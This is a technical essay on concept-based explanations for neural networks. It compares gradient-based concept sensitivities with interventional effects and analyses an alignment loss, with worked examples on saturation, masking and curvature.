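# Training neural networks so that gradient-based concept effects match interventional ones, and whether this makes explanations faithful

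## Two ways to measure what a concept does to a prediction

Concept-based explanations account for a neural network's prediction in terms of attributes that people have words for, such as "has a yellow belly" or "shows a bone spur". Older methods mostly marked the pixels that mattered. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give the example of a classifier that tags a photograph of a red sports car as "positive". A heat map would highlight the car but wouldn't show whether the prediction depended on the car's presence, its red color or its sportiness.

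A concept-based explanation usually gives each concept one number, meant to express how much that concept mattered for the output. An analyst can calculate this number by taking the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as the concept's value changes by a tiny amount. The analyst can also intervene by switching the concept off, running the rest of the network again and recording how much the output changes. The two results often differ, and can differ by a factor of 64 even in a model with two concepts. Some researchers therefore train networks with an added penalty, the alignment loss, which pushes the two sets of numbers closer together. Researchers still disagree about whether this training makes explanations more faithful to the network or only raises their score.

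### Concepts inside a network

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) defines a concept as a match between a set of descriptions and the set of objects that satisfy them. For example, the word "red" is matched with the set of red things. When membership is uncertain, the concept becomes the probability that an input belongs to the set. A network can represent that probability, or a score that stands for it, in a single unit.

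Concept bottleneck models have such units by design. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes the model as f(g(x)). Here g maps an input x, such as a photograph, to k concept values, c. The concept head, f, takes only those values and maps them to the output. The paper's bird model sorts photographs into 200 species using 112 yes-or-no attributes, and its head is a single linear layer. Its knee model grades arthritis in x-rays using 10 clinical findings, and its head is a three-layer network. The arrangement has hardly changed since. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses it with "concept detectors" in place of g and a "front-end model" in place of f.

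Most networks have no bottleneck, so analysts look for concepts as directions in a hidden layer. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the standard method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find "striped", they run pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network, record the activations at one layer, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The concept activation vector is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and the layers above the chosen one serve as the head.

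Directions found in this way are less reliable than units trained to represent concepts. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to ordinary bird classifiers, the probes got 9% of the concept labels wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck models. They add that even when a probe predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to alter the activations to change only that concept. This matters for comparing gradients with interventions, because researchers can always compute the gradient along a direction but may not be able to intervene on that concept alone.

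### The gradient

The concept sensitivity J_j is the partial derivative of the chosen output with respect to concept j, taken at the current concept values:

J_j = ∂f(c) / ∂c_j

The sensitivities for all concepts together form the Jacobian. In a bottleneck model, we can compute them by differentiating the head with respect to its concept inputs. For a concept direction v in a hidden layer, Kim and colleagues use the directional derivative, which is the dot product of v with the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. If a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score, the derivative is positive.

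Their TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the fraction of images of a class for which this derivative is above zero. Because any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some vector, they refit the vector many times, typically 500, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. The TCAV score ignores the size of the derivative, so a network in which stripes barely raise the zebra score on every zebra picture gets the same TCAV score of 1 as a network in which stripes determine the prediction.

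A straight direction also cannot represent every concept. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, allow the concept to be any differentiable function g of the activations. For one concept their formula is

CG(x) = ∇g(x)ᵀ∇f(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖²

where f is here the whole model above the chosen layer. When g is linear, this is the derivative of Kim and colleagues with a different divisor, the squared length of the vector in place of its length. The divisor can reverse a ranking. In a small network whose output is 0.1 times the first concept plus the second, Bai and colleagues compute both versions at a hidden layer that stores the first concept at a hundredth of its size. Dividing by the length gives 10 for the first concept and 1 for the second. Dividing by the squared length gives 0.1 and 1, the true derivatives. They rarely find such extreme scaling in trained networks, and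 there the choice of divisor makes little difference.

Their second example is harder to dismiss. Let the output be x₀ + x₁, and let the concepts be x₀ and x₀ + 0.1x₁, which overlap heavily. Treated one at a time, both concepts get a score of about 1. Treated jointly, so that each derivative holds the other concept fixed, they get scores of −9 and 10. Both pairs of scores are correct. A partial derivative measures the effect of changing one variable while holding others fixed, and for overlapping concepts the result depends heavily on what is held fixed. A bottleneck makes this choice by design, because the concept units are the head's inputs and each derivative therefore holds the other units fixed.

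### The intervention

The interventional concept effect δ_j is the output with concept j present minus the output with it absent, all other concepts staying at their current values:

δ_j = f(c with c_j = 1) − f(c with c_j = 0)

Intervening on a concept in a bottleneck model means editing one unit and rerunning the head. Koh and colleagues designed their models to allow such edits, so that a radiologist who spots a wrongly predicted bone spur can correct the unit and get a new grade. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) extends these edits, made separately for each input, to networks without a bottleneck.

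The head of the bird model takes logits, raw scores with no fixed range, so 1 and 0 are not natural values for "present" and "absent". Koh and colleagues instead set the unit to the 95th percentile of its training values for present and the 5th for absent. With a linear head and an output read as a raw score, the effect is then the weight times the distance between the percentiles, while the gradient is the weight alone, so a fair comparison has to multiply the gradient by that distance. When Koh and colleagues fed the head probabilities instead of logits, edits became simpler and worked better, but the species error rose from 0.199 to 0.224.

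Averaging over many inputs gives a population quantity. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define it as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where I is an image, C is the concept, E is the average and "do" is the standard notation for setting a variable by force instead of observing it. Statisticians know the same quantity as the average treatment effect.

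The "do" is needed because concepts can be correlated in the data. Suppose cars and bicycles usually appear together in the training photographs, but the classifier has learned to detect bicycles without using cars. Pictures with cars will still get higher bicycle scores on average, because more of them contain bicycles. If we explained the scores by that association, we would list cars as a reason, even though editing them out would not change the output.

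Goyal and colleagues tested this with images of a single coloured bar, where the class is the bar's orientation and the concept is its colour. Since they generated the images, they could recolour each bar and measure the true effect. In one dataset, 90% of horizontal bars were red and 90% of vertical bars were green. The trained network's predictions still didn't depend on colour, so CaCE was zero, yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. In a dataset with a milder 60/40 imbalance, the true effect was again zero, but the difference in average output between red and green bars was 0.21 and the TCAV score was 0.76.

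Their description of TCAV as relying purely on correlation is an overstatement, because the derivative is a property of the network. Correlation probably enters earlier, through the concept vector, because a classifier trained to tell green bars from red ones in a skewed dataset can pick up orientation as well as colour. The problem is worse because the score doesn't depend on the derivative's size, so even a negligible slope of constant sign gives 1.0. The bars experiment is therefore good evidence against reading a TCAV score as an effect size, but weaker evidence against using gradients at all.

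CaCE also differs from δ_j in that it measures the effect of changing the picture rather than a unit inside the network. This is closer to what people mean by removing a concept, but it requires an altered picture. Where Goyal and colleagues could not edit pictures directly, they trained a generative model to produce the altered versions. Population estimates from this model were close (0.59 against a true 0.58 in a heavily skewed bars dataset), but a variant that also works for single images gave 0.30 on the same data.

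An average can also hide what happens in a single case. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, point out that a property that matters across a dataset may be out of sight or overshadowed in one image. They add that any comparison of two endpoints can miss changes in between. Suppose the hair in a portrait of a young person is edited from brown to grey to white. An age classifier may predict a higher age for grey hair and then return to a low one for white, because dyed white hair is common among the young. The difference between the endpoints is near zero, although hair colour changed the output a great deal between them. Their score therefore averages the size of the slope over a series of gradual edits, and they present it as an extension of CaCE.

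### What "faithful" means here

A concept explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the model. Whether the unit represents the concept and whether the model accurately describes the world are separate questions.

Whether a unit represents its concept depends on how the network maps inputs to units. Koh and colleagues trained one version of the knee model with little weight on getting the concepts right. When they replaced its predicted concept values with the correct ones, its grading got slightly worse, which suggests that the head had been using the units for something other than their labels. High accuracy on the concept labels does not rule this out. Marconato and colleagues note that it fails to detect concept leakage, in which a unit carries information beyond the concept it is named after. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a more direct check, which raised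 the units of concepts known to be present and then repeated the edit with the labels shuffled among the units. The benefit depended on matching labels to the correct units.

A concept's effect on a model's prediction can differ from its effect in the world. Koh and colleagues state that their interventions act on the model's predicted concept, "not on that concept in reality". In their example, knee swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it. If a model uses swelling to predict the arthritis grade, an explanation that gives swelling a large effect is correct about the model, even though reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

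*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and most later work uses this definition. The paper distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. To show how much the two can differ, it describes a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task because a sensible-looking highlight signals a correct answer, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached that answer.

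From this they conclude that a test of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement or human-provided correct answers. They also warn that a method called "inherently interpretable" must be shown to be so, which applies to bottleneck models as much as to any other kind. They ask for faithfulness to be graded by degree instead of judged as pass or fail, since every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails.

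There is no direct measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. It says that researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. The interventional effect is one of these proxies. It is a strong one because it measures what the network does when someone changes it, but agreement with δ_j is not the same as faithfulness.

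### Saturation: a worked example

Take a head with two concepts and a probability as its output:

p = sigmoid(6c₁ + 6c₂ − 3)

The sigmoid function maps any number, called the logit, to a value between 0 and 1. When both concepts are present, c = (1, 1), the logit is 9 and p is 0.99988. The derivative of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so the gradient of p with respect to c₁ is 6 × 0.99988 × 0.00012, or about 0.0007. Removing c₁ lowers the logit to 3 and p to 0.9526. The interventional effect is therefore about 0.047, roughly 64 times the gradient.

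This is saturation. At a logit of 9 the sigmoid curve is almost flat, and the gradient registers only the slope at that spot. The intervention travels from 9 down to 3, where the curve has begun to bend. Other starting points give other mismatches, and the gradient is not always the smaller number:

| Concept values (c₁, c₂) | Gradient of p for c₁ | Effect of c₁ on p | Gradient of the logit | Effect on the logit |
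|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.0007 | 0.047 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 0.27 | 0.91 | 6 | 6 |
| (0.5, 0) | 1.50 | 0.91 | 6 | 6 |

The disagreement disappears when both effects are measured on the logit, which is linear in the concepts and so has the same slope everywhere. Much of the gap between two explanations can therefore come from the choice of output scale. Kim and colleagues took their derivatives on the logit, which avoids this problem, but the logit isn't necessarily the right scale. A doctor who wants to know whether a finding changes the diagnosis cares about p, and on that scale c₁ matters little while c₂ is present. With more than two classes, an effect can even have opposite signs on the two scales, because a concept may raise the logit of one class but lower its probability by raising the other logits more.

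Both 0.0007 and 0.047 are correct for this head, but the first is its slope at a point and the second is its response to removing a concept. It is an error to read the slope as the response. Measuring removals one at a time can also mislead. Removing either c₁ or c₂ alone lowers the prediction by 0.047, but removing both lowers it by 0.95, because either concept is nearly sufficient without the other. One-at-a-time effects therefore understate concepts that can substitute for each other, and a training loss that matches J_j to δ_j has the same limitation.

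Reading the logit does not help when the flat region lies deeper in the network. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied large language models, whose attention heads distribute weight over earlier words through a softmax, a function related to the sigmoid. When one word already has nearly all the weight, the gradient is close to zero. In a model with 12 billion parameters, they found many components that the gradient ranked as unimportant but that had large effects on intervention. Replacing many of these components changed the attention weights a great deal, as expected if saturation caused the errors. They removed a large share of these errors by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only after it.

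### What each measurement costs

Even if interventions are the better guide to what happens when a concept is removed, they take more computation than gradients. One backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back through the network, yields the gradient of that output with respect to every concept at once. Interventions need a separate forward pass, a fresh run of the network, for each concept. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) makes the same comparison for language models, where measuring the effects of N components takes N interventions per prompt, but one backward pass estimates all N. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions in one 70-billion-parameter model on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, which makes intervening on every position infeasible.

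The argument is much weaker for a small bottleneck model. The concept values are already there, so only the head has to run again, which for the bird model means 112 passes through one linear layer. Interventions even require less computation for finding the effect of every attribute on every species, because each pass gives the change in all 200 outputs, while a backward pass covers only one. Gradients do save meaningful computation when the head makes up most of a large network or when there are thousands of concepts.

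Gradient estimates save computation but can be poor approximations. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares them with measured effects for the connections inside a language model and finds a weak relation (R² = 0.27), meaning that one accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. The estimates were about twice the true effect, whereas in the sigmoid example the gradient underestimates the effect at c = (1, 1).

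Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse such errors with a Taylor expansion. The first term is the gradient times the distance moved. The leading error term is half the curvature along the move times the distance squared. The relevant curvature is that of the whole downstream network, which was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself and almost uncorrelated with it. Adding the curvature term takes about three times as much computation as a plain backward pass. As Zhang and Wang recognise, this correction is not enough for large moves, and switching a concept from 1 to 0 is a large move. In the sigmoid example, it raises the estimate from 0.0007 to 0.003, still far from 0.047. For such cases, they split the move into several steps and compute the gradient and curvature for each, which gives up part of the computational saving.

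All these repairs improve the estimate without changing the network. The alignment loss instead trains the network so that its gradients match its responses to interventions, and one backward pass is then enough to estimate a concept's effect.

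## The alignment loss, term by term

A concept bottleneck model normally learns from two losses. The task loss penalises wrong outputs, and the concept loss penalises concept values that disagree with the labels. Alignment training adds a third term:

L = L_task + L_concept + λ(1 − cos(m ⊙ J, m ⊙ δ))

J is the vector of concept sensitivities at the current input, and δ is the vector of interventional concept effects. The mask m has a 1 for each active concept and a 0 for every other, so multiplying a vector by m entry by entry (written ⊙) keeps only the active concepts. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. λ sets the weight of the alignment loss relative to the other two losses.

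The formula is a general statement of the idea rather than the objective of a particular paper, but published methods contain parts of it. The cosine term has a close precedent in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2020), which adds λ(1 − cos) to an ordinary task loss. That term aligns the gradient over input features with the difference between a training example and a minimally edited version with another label, such as a film review rewritten from positive to negative. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) trains a network so that two explanation methods agree about it, but both methods rely on gradients. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) builds the training loss from the effects of interventions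 on named concepts, but does not match gradients to those effects.

### One training step

Take one photograph with four concepts, of which the labels mark the first two as active.

1. The concept predictor g turns the photograph into concept values c, and the head turns those into the output f(c).
2. Automatic differentiation, the software routine that applies the chain rule, works back from the output to c and returns J. The software keeps a record of this calculation because step 5 has to differentiate it.
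3. For each active concept, the head runs again on a copy of c with that concept set to its "absent" value. The original output minus the new one is δ_j.
4. The mask removes the inactive concepts, and the cosine of the remaining entries gives the alignment term.
5. A backward pass computes how the total loss changes with each weight, and the optimiser adjusts the weights.

Suppose step 2 returns J = (0.2, 1.5, 0.1, 0.9) and the full vector of effects, if measured, would be δ = (1.0, 1.2, 0.0, 0.1). For the two inactive concepts, δ is the effect of inserting the concept. The masked vectors are (0.2, 1.5) and (1.0, 1.2). Their dot product is 2.0 and the product of their lengths is 2.364, so the cosine is 0.846 and the alignment term is 0.154λ.

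Step 3 uses the original output in place of the output at c_j = 1, which is exact only when the predicted value is 1. If the model gives "yellow belly" a value of 0.8, the strict definition requires a second run with the value raised to 1. With this shortcut, the intervention only changes the value from 0.8 to 0, so a fair comparison also multiplies J_j by 0.8.

Step 5 differentiates a quantity that is already a derivative. For a head with one hidden unit, f(c) = w₂φ(w₁c), the sensitivity is J = w₂w₁φ′(w₁c). The loss can change J through both weights, and through c only if φ′ varies with its argument. ReLU, which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise, has a slope of either 0 or 1. With a ReLU head and a logit as output, the alignment loss can therefore change the head's weights through J, but it sends no gradient through J to the concept predictor.

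Rountree and colleagues train with only the task and concept losses at first, then add their causal terms after this warm-up. The same order makes sense for an alignment loss. Early in training, the units do not yet represent their concepts, so there is little point in matching the units' effects.

### What a step costs

According to Teney and colleagues, differentiating through the gradient takes two extra backpropagations through the whole model for each mini-batch, the group of examples that share one weight update. Interventions also require an extra run of the head for each active concept in each photograph, which comes to 1,920 runs for a batch of 64 photographs with 30 active concepts each. Without the mask, the head would run for all 112 concepts of the bird model, or 7,168 times per batch. These runs add much computation only if the head is large.

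Developers can cut the number further by sampling. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes a training penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept makes the prediction worse. There are many orders in which to correct five concepts, so the training code draws a few corrections at random for each mini-batch. Sampling also works for an alignment loss based on squared error, because a random sample of concepts, suitably scaled, gives the right total on average. It works poorly for a loss based on the cosine, because the cosine of a few entries does not estimate the cosine of the whole vector. For a sample of one concept, the cosine is always 1 or −1.

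Computing the Jacobian becomes the slow part when a network has many outputs of interest, because automatic differentiation takes one backward pass per output. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) deals with an extreme case of this problem, although its loss has no δ. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. The researchers train one autoencoder at the input of a fully connected block in a language model and another at its output. They add a penalty on the absolute size of every entry in the Jacobian between the two sets of features, so that each output feature depends on few input features.

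With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian for one token (a word or piece of a word) has about a billion entries, and for a batch of 1,000 tokens about a trillion. But the autoencoders Farnik and colleagues train keep only the k largest features per token. With k = 32, this leaves 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries per token. They make the other entries exactly zero by including the selection of the top k in the function they differentiate. Ordinary automatic differentiation would still need k backward passes, so they derived a formula by hand that takes three matrix multiplications. Training a pair of autoencoders this way took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one standard autoencoder, so the Jacobian penalty added only about 6 minutes to the time for two.

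When the alignment loss covers a single output, sparsity saves computation almost entirely by reducing the number of interventions, because one backward pass already covers every concept. A loss covering all 200 species in the bird model would need 200 backward passes per photograph, so sparsity could also reduce gradient computation more.

### Cosine or squared error

The cosine compares only the directions of J and δ. In the sigmoid example with both concepts present, J is (0.0007, 0.0007) and δ is (0.047, 0.047), so the cosine is exactly 1 and the alignment loss is zero, although the gradient understates each effect by a factor of 64. Training with a cosine can therefore make gradients match interventions on the relative importance of concepts but not on the sizes of their effects, and the factor by which the sizes are wrong may vary between inputs. When the cosine is close to 1 for an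 input, a user can find the factor by measuring one intervention on that input, then multiply the whole gradient by it.

Some methods can compare only direction. The target of Teney and colleagues is a displacement between two inputs, and there is no reason to expect its length to equal that of a gradient. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose correlation over squared error because the scores of different explanation methods have different scales. J and δ are on the same scale once each sensitivity is multiplied by the distance of the corresponding intervention, so the alignment loss can use squared error. In the four-concept example, the masked squared error is 0.8² + 0.3² = 0.73, and most of it comes from the first concept, whose effect the gradient underestimates by a factor of five.

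A weakness of squared error is that the optimiser can reduce it by making the output respond less to all concepts. Halving every sensitivity and every effect, for example, cuts the squared error to a quarter but leaves a cosine unchanged. Squared error also gives most weight to the inputs with the largest effects, whereas a cosine counts every input equally, including those where no concept matters much.

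Equal weighting causes trouble in saturated regions, as the derivative of the cosine with respect to J shows:

∂cos/∂J = (1/‖J‖) · (δ/‖δ‖ − cos(J, δ) · J/‖J‖)

The second factor is perpendicular to J, so a small step turns the vector without stretching it. The first factor grows as J shrinks. At the saturated point of the sigmoid example, J has a length of about 0.001, so a slight misalignment would produce a gradient with respect to J about a thousand times as large as it would if J had length 1. When the output is a probability, a network that fits its training data well is saturated on many inputs. The cosine is also undefined when either vector is zero. Programmers usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid both problems.

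A cosine of 0.846 is unremarkable for two positive effects. If both directions are random, with every angle in the positive quadrant equally likely, the average cosine is 8/π², or about 0.81. The same value would be much stronger evidence of alignment for vectors with many components, because unrelated directions then have cosines near zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, can therefore treat a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 as a sign that a learned feature matches a particular neuron in a language model. Reports of alignment scores for concepts should include the number of active concepts and preferably the score for a randomly shuffled J.

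Correlation works less well on short vectors. The Pearson correlation, which Schwarzschild and colleagues combine with a rank correlation, is the cosine after subtracting each vector's mean. With two active concepts, it can only be 1 or −1. It is 1 for the masked example because the second concept has a larger value than the first in both J and δ, although the factor is 7.5 in one and 1.2 in the other.

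### Logit, margin or probability

J and δ must both be computed for a single output number, and researchers who measure interventions have chosen different ones. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) removes concepts and measures the drop in a class's logit. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses the margin between a target class and a chosen rival, such as beagle against English foxhound. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removes concepts from a language model and records the change in the probability of its answer.

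The softmax function, which converts logits z into probabilities p, explains how these measurements can disagree. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses the Jacobian of the softmax to translate small changes in logits into changes in probability. Written out for class i, the translation is

Δp_i ≈ p_i(Δz_i − Σ_k p_k Δz_k)

A class becomes more probable only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average of all the rises. Suppose three species have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and inserting a concept raises their logits by 1, 2 and 0. The first species' logit rises by less than the weighted average of 1.3, so its probability falls from 0.5 to about 0.31. Its logit margin over the second species falls by 1, while its margin over the third grows by 1.

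Teney and colleagues take gradients of the logits so that each derivative depends on only one class, which also keeps the final softmax from flattening J. However, a logit can change without affecting the prediction, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged. The logit margin between the top two classes cancels this common shift and doesn't saturate, so it is the better default for most classifiers. Probability is the hardest to train with because J nearly vanishes on confident predictions.

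For the linear head of the bird model, there is no mismatch for the alignment loss to reduce when the output is the logit or the margin, because J times the distance of the intervention already equals δ at every input. Alignment training has an effect only where the mapping from concepts to output is nonlinear.

### What "absent" means

An intervention that removes a concept has to set it to some value, and the choice of value can change δ more than training does. In the sigmoid example with both concepts present, setting c₁ to 0 lowers the probability by 0.047. Setting it to 0.5, to represent uncertainty about whether the concept is present, lowers the probability by only 0.0024. Both choices are reasonable, so anyone reporting an explanation has to specify which one it uses, and the loss has to use the same one.

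*DiConStruct* (2024) sets a concept to 0 or 1 and leaves the other concept predictions fixed, the same comparison as in the definition of δ_j. Zero is a natural choice if the units hold probabilities. For other kinds of unit, zero may have no meaning, and the head may never have received it in training. Rountree and colleagues represent each concept as a vector instead of a single number and train the vector's length to indicate presence, so that a length near zero means the concept is absent. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, regularly masking words during training for the language model to fill in. The model learns a representation of "no information at this position", so removing a word at test time gives it a kind of input that occurred in training. A designer could also hide concepts at random during training,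 although the resulting δ would measure the effect of not knowing whether a concept is present.

The value can instead come from data. For one of their losses, Rountree and colleagues fit a generative model to the concept vectors and sample from it what concept j would probably look like for this input if its label were flipped. These samples are realistic but vary, so δ is noisy unless the training code averages several.

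Some concepts have no absent state, such as a bird's bill colour, which can be black, yellow or red. For these concepts, Goyal and colleagues take the image's own value as the base and average the effects of changing it to each of the other values.

The reference also includes the values of the other concepts. δ_j leaves them unchanged, whereas the sufficiency loss of Rountree and colleagues switches each concept on with all the others at zero. In the sigmoid example, the sufficiency loss therefore gives c₁ an effect of 0.91 instead of 0.047.

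*Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (2021) trains a network's causal effects to follow an expert's expectations. It matches gradients with gradients, partly because this requires no baseline value and no estimate of interventional averages. The alignment loss can't use only gradients, because one side of its comparison is an intervention.

### Which side moves

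J and δ come from the same weights, so an optimiser can reduce their disagreement by changing J or by changing δ, which means altering how the head responds to interventions. A stop-gradient on δ treats it as a constant during the backward pass, so the gradient includes only the weights' effect on J.

Blocking the gradient through δ saves memory, because the software doesn't have to store the intervention runs for the backward pass. It also seems right in principle, since δ is supposed to be the target for J. Teney and colleagues don't have to make this choice, because their target comes from the data and doesn't depend on the weights.

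But a stop-gradient does not hold δ still. Take a head with one concept, f(c) = ac + bc², at c = 1. The gradient is a + 2b and the effect of removal is a + b. A cosine is useless for one concept, so let the loss be (J − δ)², with a step size of 0.1 and no task loss:

| | a | b | J | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| After one step, δ blocked | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
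| After one step, δ free | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.80 | 1.40 |
| At the end, δ blocked | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| At the end, δ free | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Blocking δ changes it more than leaving it unblocked. With δ blocked, the optimiser lowers a to reduce J, but the backward pass leaves out the equal fall in δ. In a full training run, the task loss limits this drift only as far as it affects predictions on the training data. The stop-gradient changes which updates the gradient favours but does not hold δ fixed, so developers who want to know whether the model's responses changed have to measure δ before and after training. Computing δ from a frozen copy of the head would fix the target, but the trained head's responses could still move away from it.

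Another decision is whether the alignment loss should update the concept predictor. If it does, the optimiser can lower the loss by shifting concept values to places where the head is less curved, which may make the concepts less accurate. The training code for *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* prevents this by detaching the predicted concepts inside the intervention penalty. The penalty can then update the task head and a side channel that carries other information, while the concept predictor still learns from the ordinary losses. *DiConStruct* similarly confines the gradients of one of its losses to a single component.

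### What the mask leaves out

Without the mask, the cosine in the four-concept example falls from 0.846 to 0.757. Almost all of the difference comes from the fourth concept, whose sensitivity is 0.9 although inserting it would change the output by only 0.1. The masked loss does not depend on this sensitivity, so if it were 5 instead of 0.9, the masked cosine would still be 0.846, while the unmasked one would drop to 0.31. An analyst who read the gradient for all four concepts would then mistake an absent concept with little effect for the most important one.

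One reason to accept this is that a user who asks why the model identified a bird usually wants to hear about features the bird has. The mask also saves one run of the head per inactive concept and keeps a long list of absent attributes from dominating the loss. Moreover, inserting a concept can create a combination that never occurs. In the flight-control task of Rountree and colleagues, an aircraft can climb or dive but not both, so inserting "dive" during a climb tests the head on a contradiction. Farnik and colleagues argue similarly for zeroing the gradients of inactive features, because switching on one more would exceed the number of active features their autoencoder can produce. However, removing "climb" without adding "dive" may also leave a state the head has never encountered.

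Rountree and colleagues nevertheless train the inactive concepts directly. Their necessity loss inserts each inactive concept and penalises the square of any resulting change in the output. This covers the entries that a mask drops, but it also pushes the effects themselves towards zero, which agreement between gradients and interventions does not require. A head trained this way might respond too weakly when a radiologist corrects the model by inserting a bone spur that the network missed. An unmasked alignment loss, or a second term with a smaller weight for inactive concepts, would require only that the gradient match the effect of insertion.

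Rountree and colleagues use the dataset's labels, which the model cannot influence, to decide which concepts the mask treats as active. After deployment there are no labels, so an explanation has to rely on the concepts the model predicts. If the model wrongly detects a concept, that concept enters the explanation even though the loss may rarely have covered it.

The masked cosine fails on inputs with one active concept. Both vectors then have a single nonzero entry, so the cosine is 1 if the signs agree and −1 if they differ, regardless of the size of J. Even the sign gets almost no training signal, because the cosine is flat on either side of zero. When the sign is wrong, the loss is 2λ, but a small change in J doesn't reduce it. In the driving task of Rountree and colleagues, exactly one of "left", "right" and "straight" is active at any moment, so adding a masked cosine loss would have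 practically no effect on the network. Tasks like this need squared error, or a loss that includes the inactive concepts.

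## What minimising the loss guarantees, and what it leaves open

Very different networks can reach an alignment loss of zero. A linear head does so automatically, and a head with complicated interactions between concepts can too. A network can also come close to zero by adjusting its logits without changing any prediction.

### When the gradient equals the effect

Start with concept j present, lower it by a step Δ and hold the other concepts fixed. If the head is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives the resulting drop in the output:

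δ_j = ΔJ_j − ½Δ²H_jj

H_jj, the curvature along concept j, is the second derivative of the output with respect to that concept. It measures how fast the slope J_j changes, and the formula uses its value at some point between the old and new concept values. Removing a concept completely means Δ = 1, so the gradient and the effect differ by half this curvature.

A linear head has no curvature, so its J and δ already agree. For other heads, an alignment loss based on squared error equals the sum of ¼H_jj² over the active concepts, so it penalises curvature along each concept separately. In the four-concept example of the previous section, the masked vectors J = (0.2, 1.5) and δ = (1.0, 1.2) correspond to curvatures of −1.6 and 0.6.

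The cosine is less strict because it compares only directions. It equals 1 whenever the ratio of curvature to slope is the same for every active concept and each effect has the same sign as its gradient. A strongly curved head can meet both conditions.

*GAUGE* (2026), a paper on classifiers that handle missing types of input, proves a bound that follows from the same formula. If the curvature along the path never exceeds some value H, the gradient estimate is off by at most ½H times the squared step. H has to bound the curvature along the whole path because the curvature at the starting point can be misleading. In the saturated sigmoid example, the starting curvature is about 21 times too small to make the Taylor formula exact. Zhang and Wang found a similar failure in Pythia-410M, a small language model. On one task, the gradient estimates had an error of 22%, and correcting them with the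 curvature at the starting point raised it to 47%.

The H_jj in the formula is a weighted average of the curvature along the path, so positive and negative curvature can cancel. For example, suppose a head with one concept computes f = 2c − 2c² + c³. At c = 1 its slope is 1, and removing the concept lowers the output by exactly 1, so the squared error is zero. But lowering the concept halfway reduces the output by 0.375, while the gradient predicts 0.5. At c = 0 the slope is 2, twice the effect of inserting the concept, and a loss that masks absent concepts does not penalise this mismatch.

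*Tangent Schrödinger Bridge Matching* (2026), a paper on models of random processes, gives a condition that would rule out such cases. Its bound on the error for a finite change holds only if the sensitivities are accurate along the whole path of the intervention. The alignment loss imposes a much weaker requirement, because it compares the gradient at one end of the path with the total change.

### Interactions between concepts

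The mixed second derivatives H_ij measure how the slope for one concept changes with another. They don't appear in the formula for δ_j, because only concept j moves. The loss can therefore be zero for a head that depends entirely on combinations, such as

f = c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂

This output is 1 when exactly one of the two concepts is present and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1), the gradient for c₁ is 1 − 2c₂ = −1, and the gradient for c₂ is also −1. Removing either concept raises the output from 0 to 1, so the interventional effect of its presence is also −1. The gradients and interventional effects therefore have a cosine of 1 and a squared error of 0. But removing both concepts leaves the output at 0, so their joint effect is 0, while adding the two individual effects predicts −2. The difference of 2 comes from the mixed term, H₁₂ = −2.

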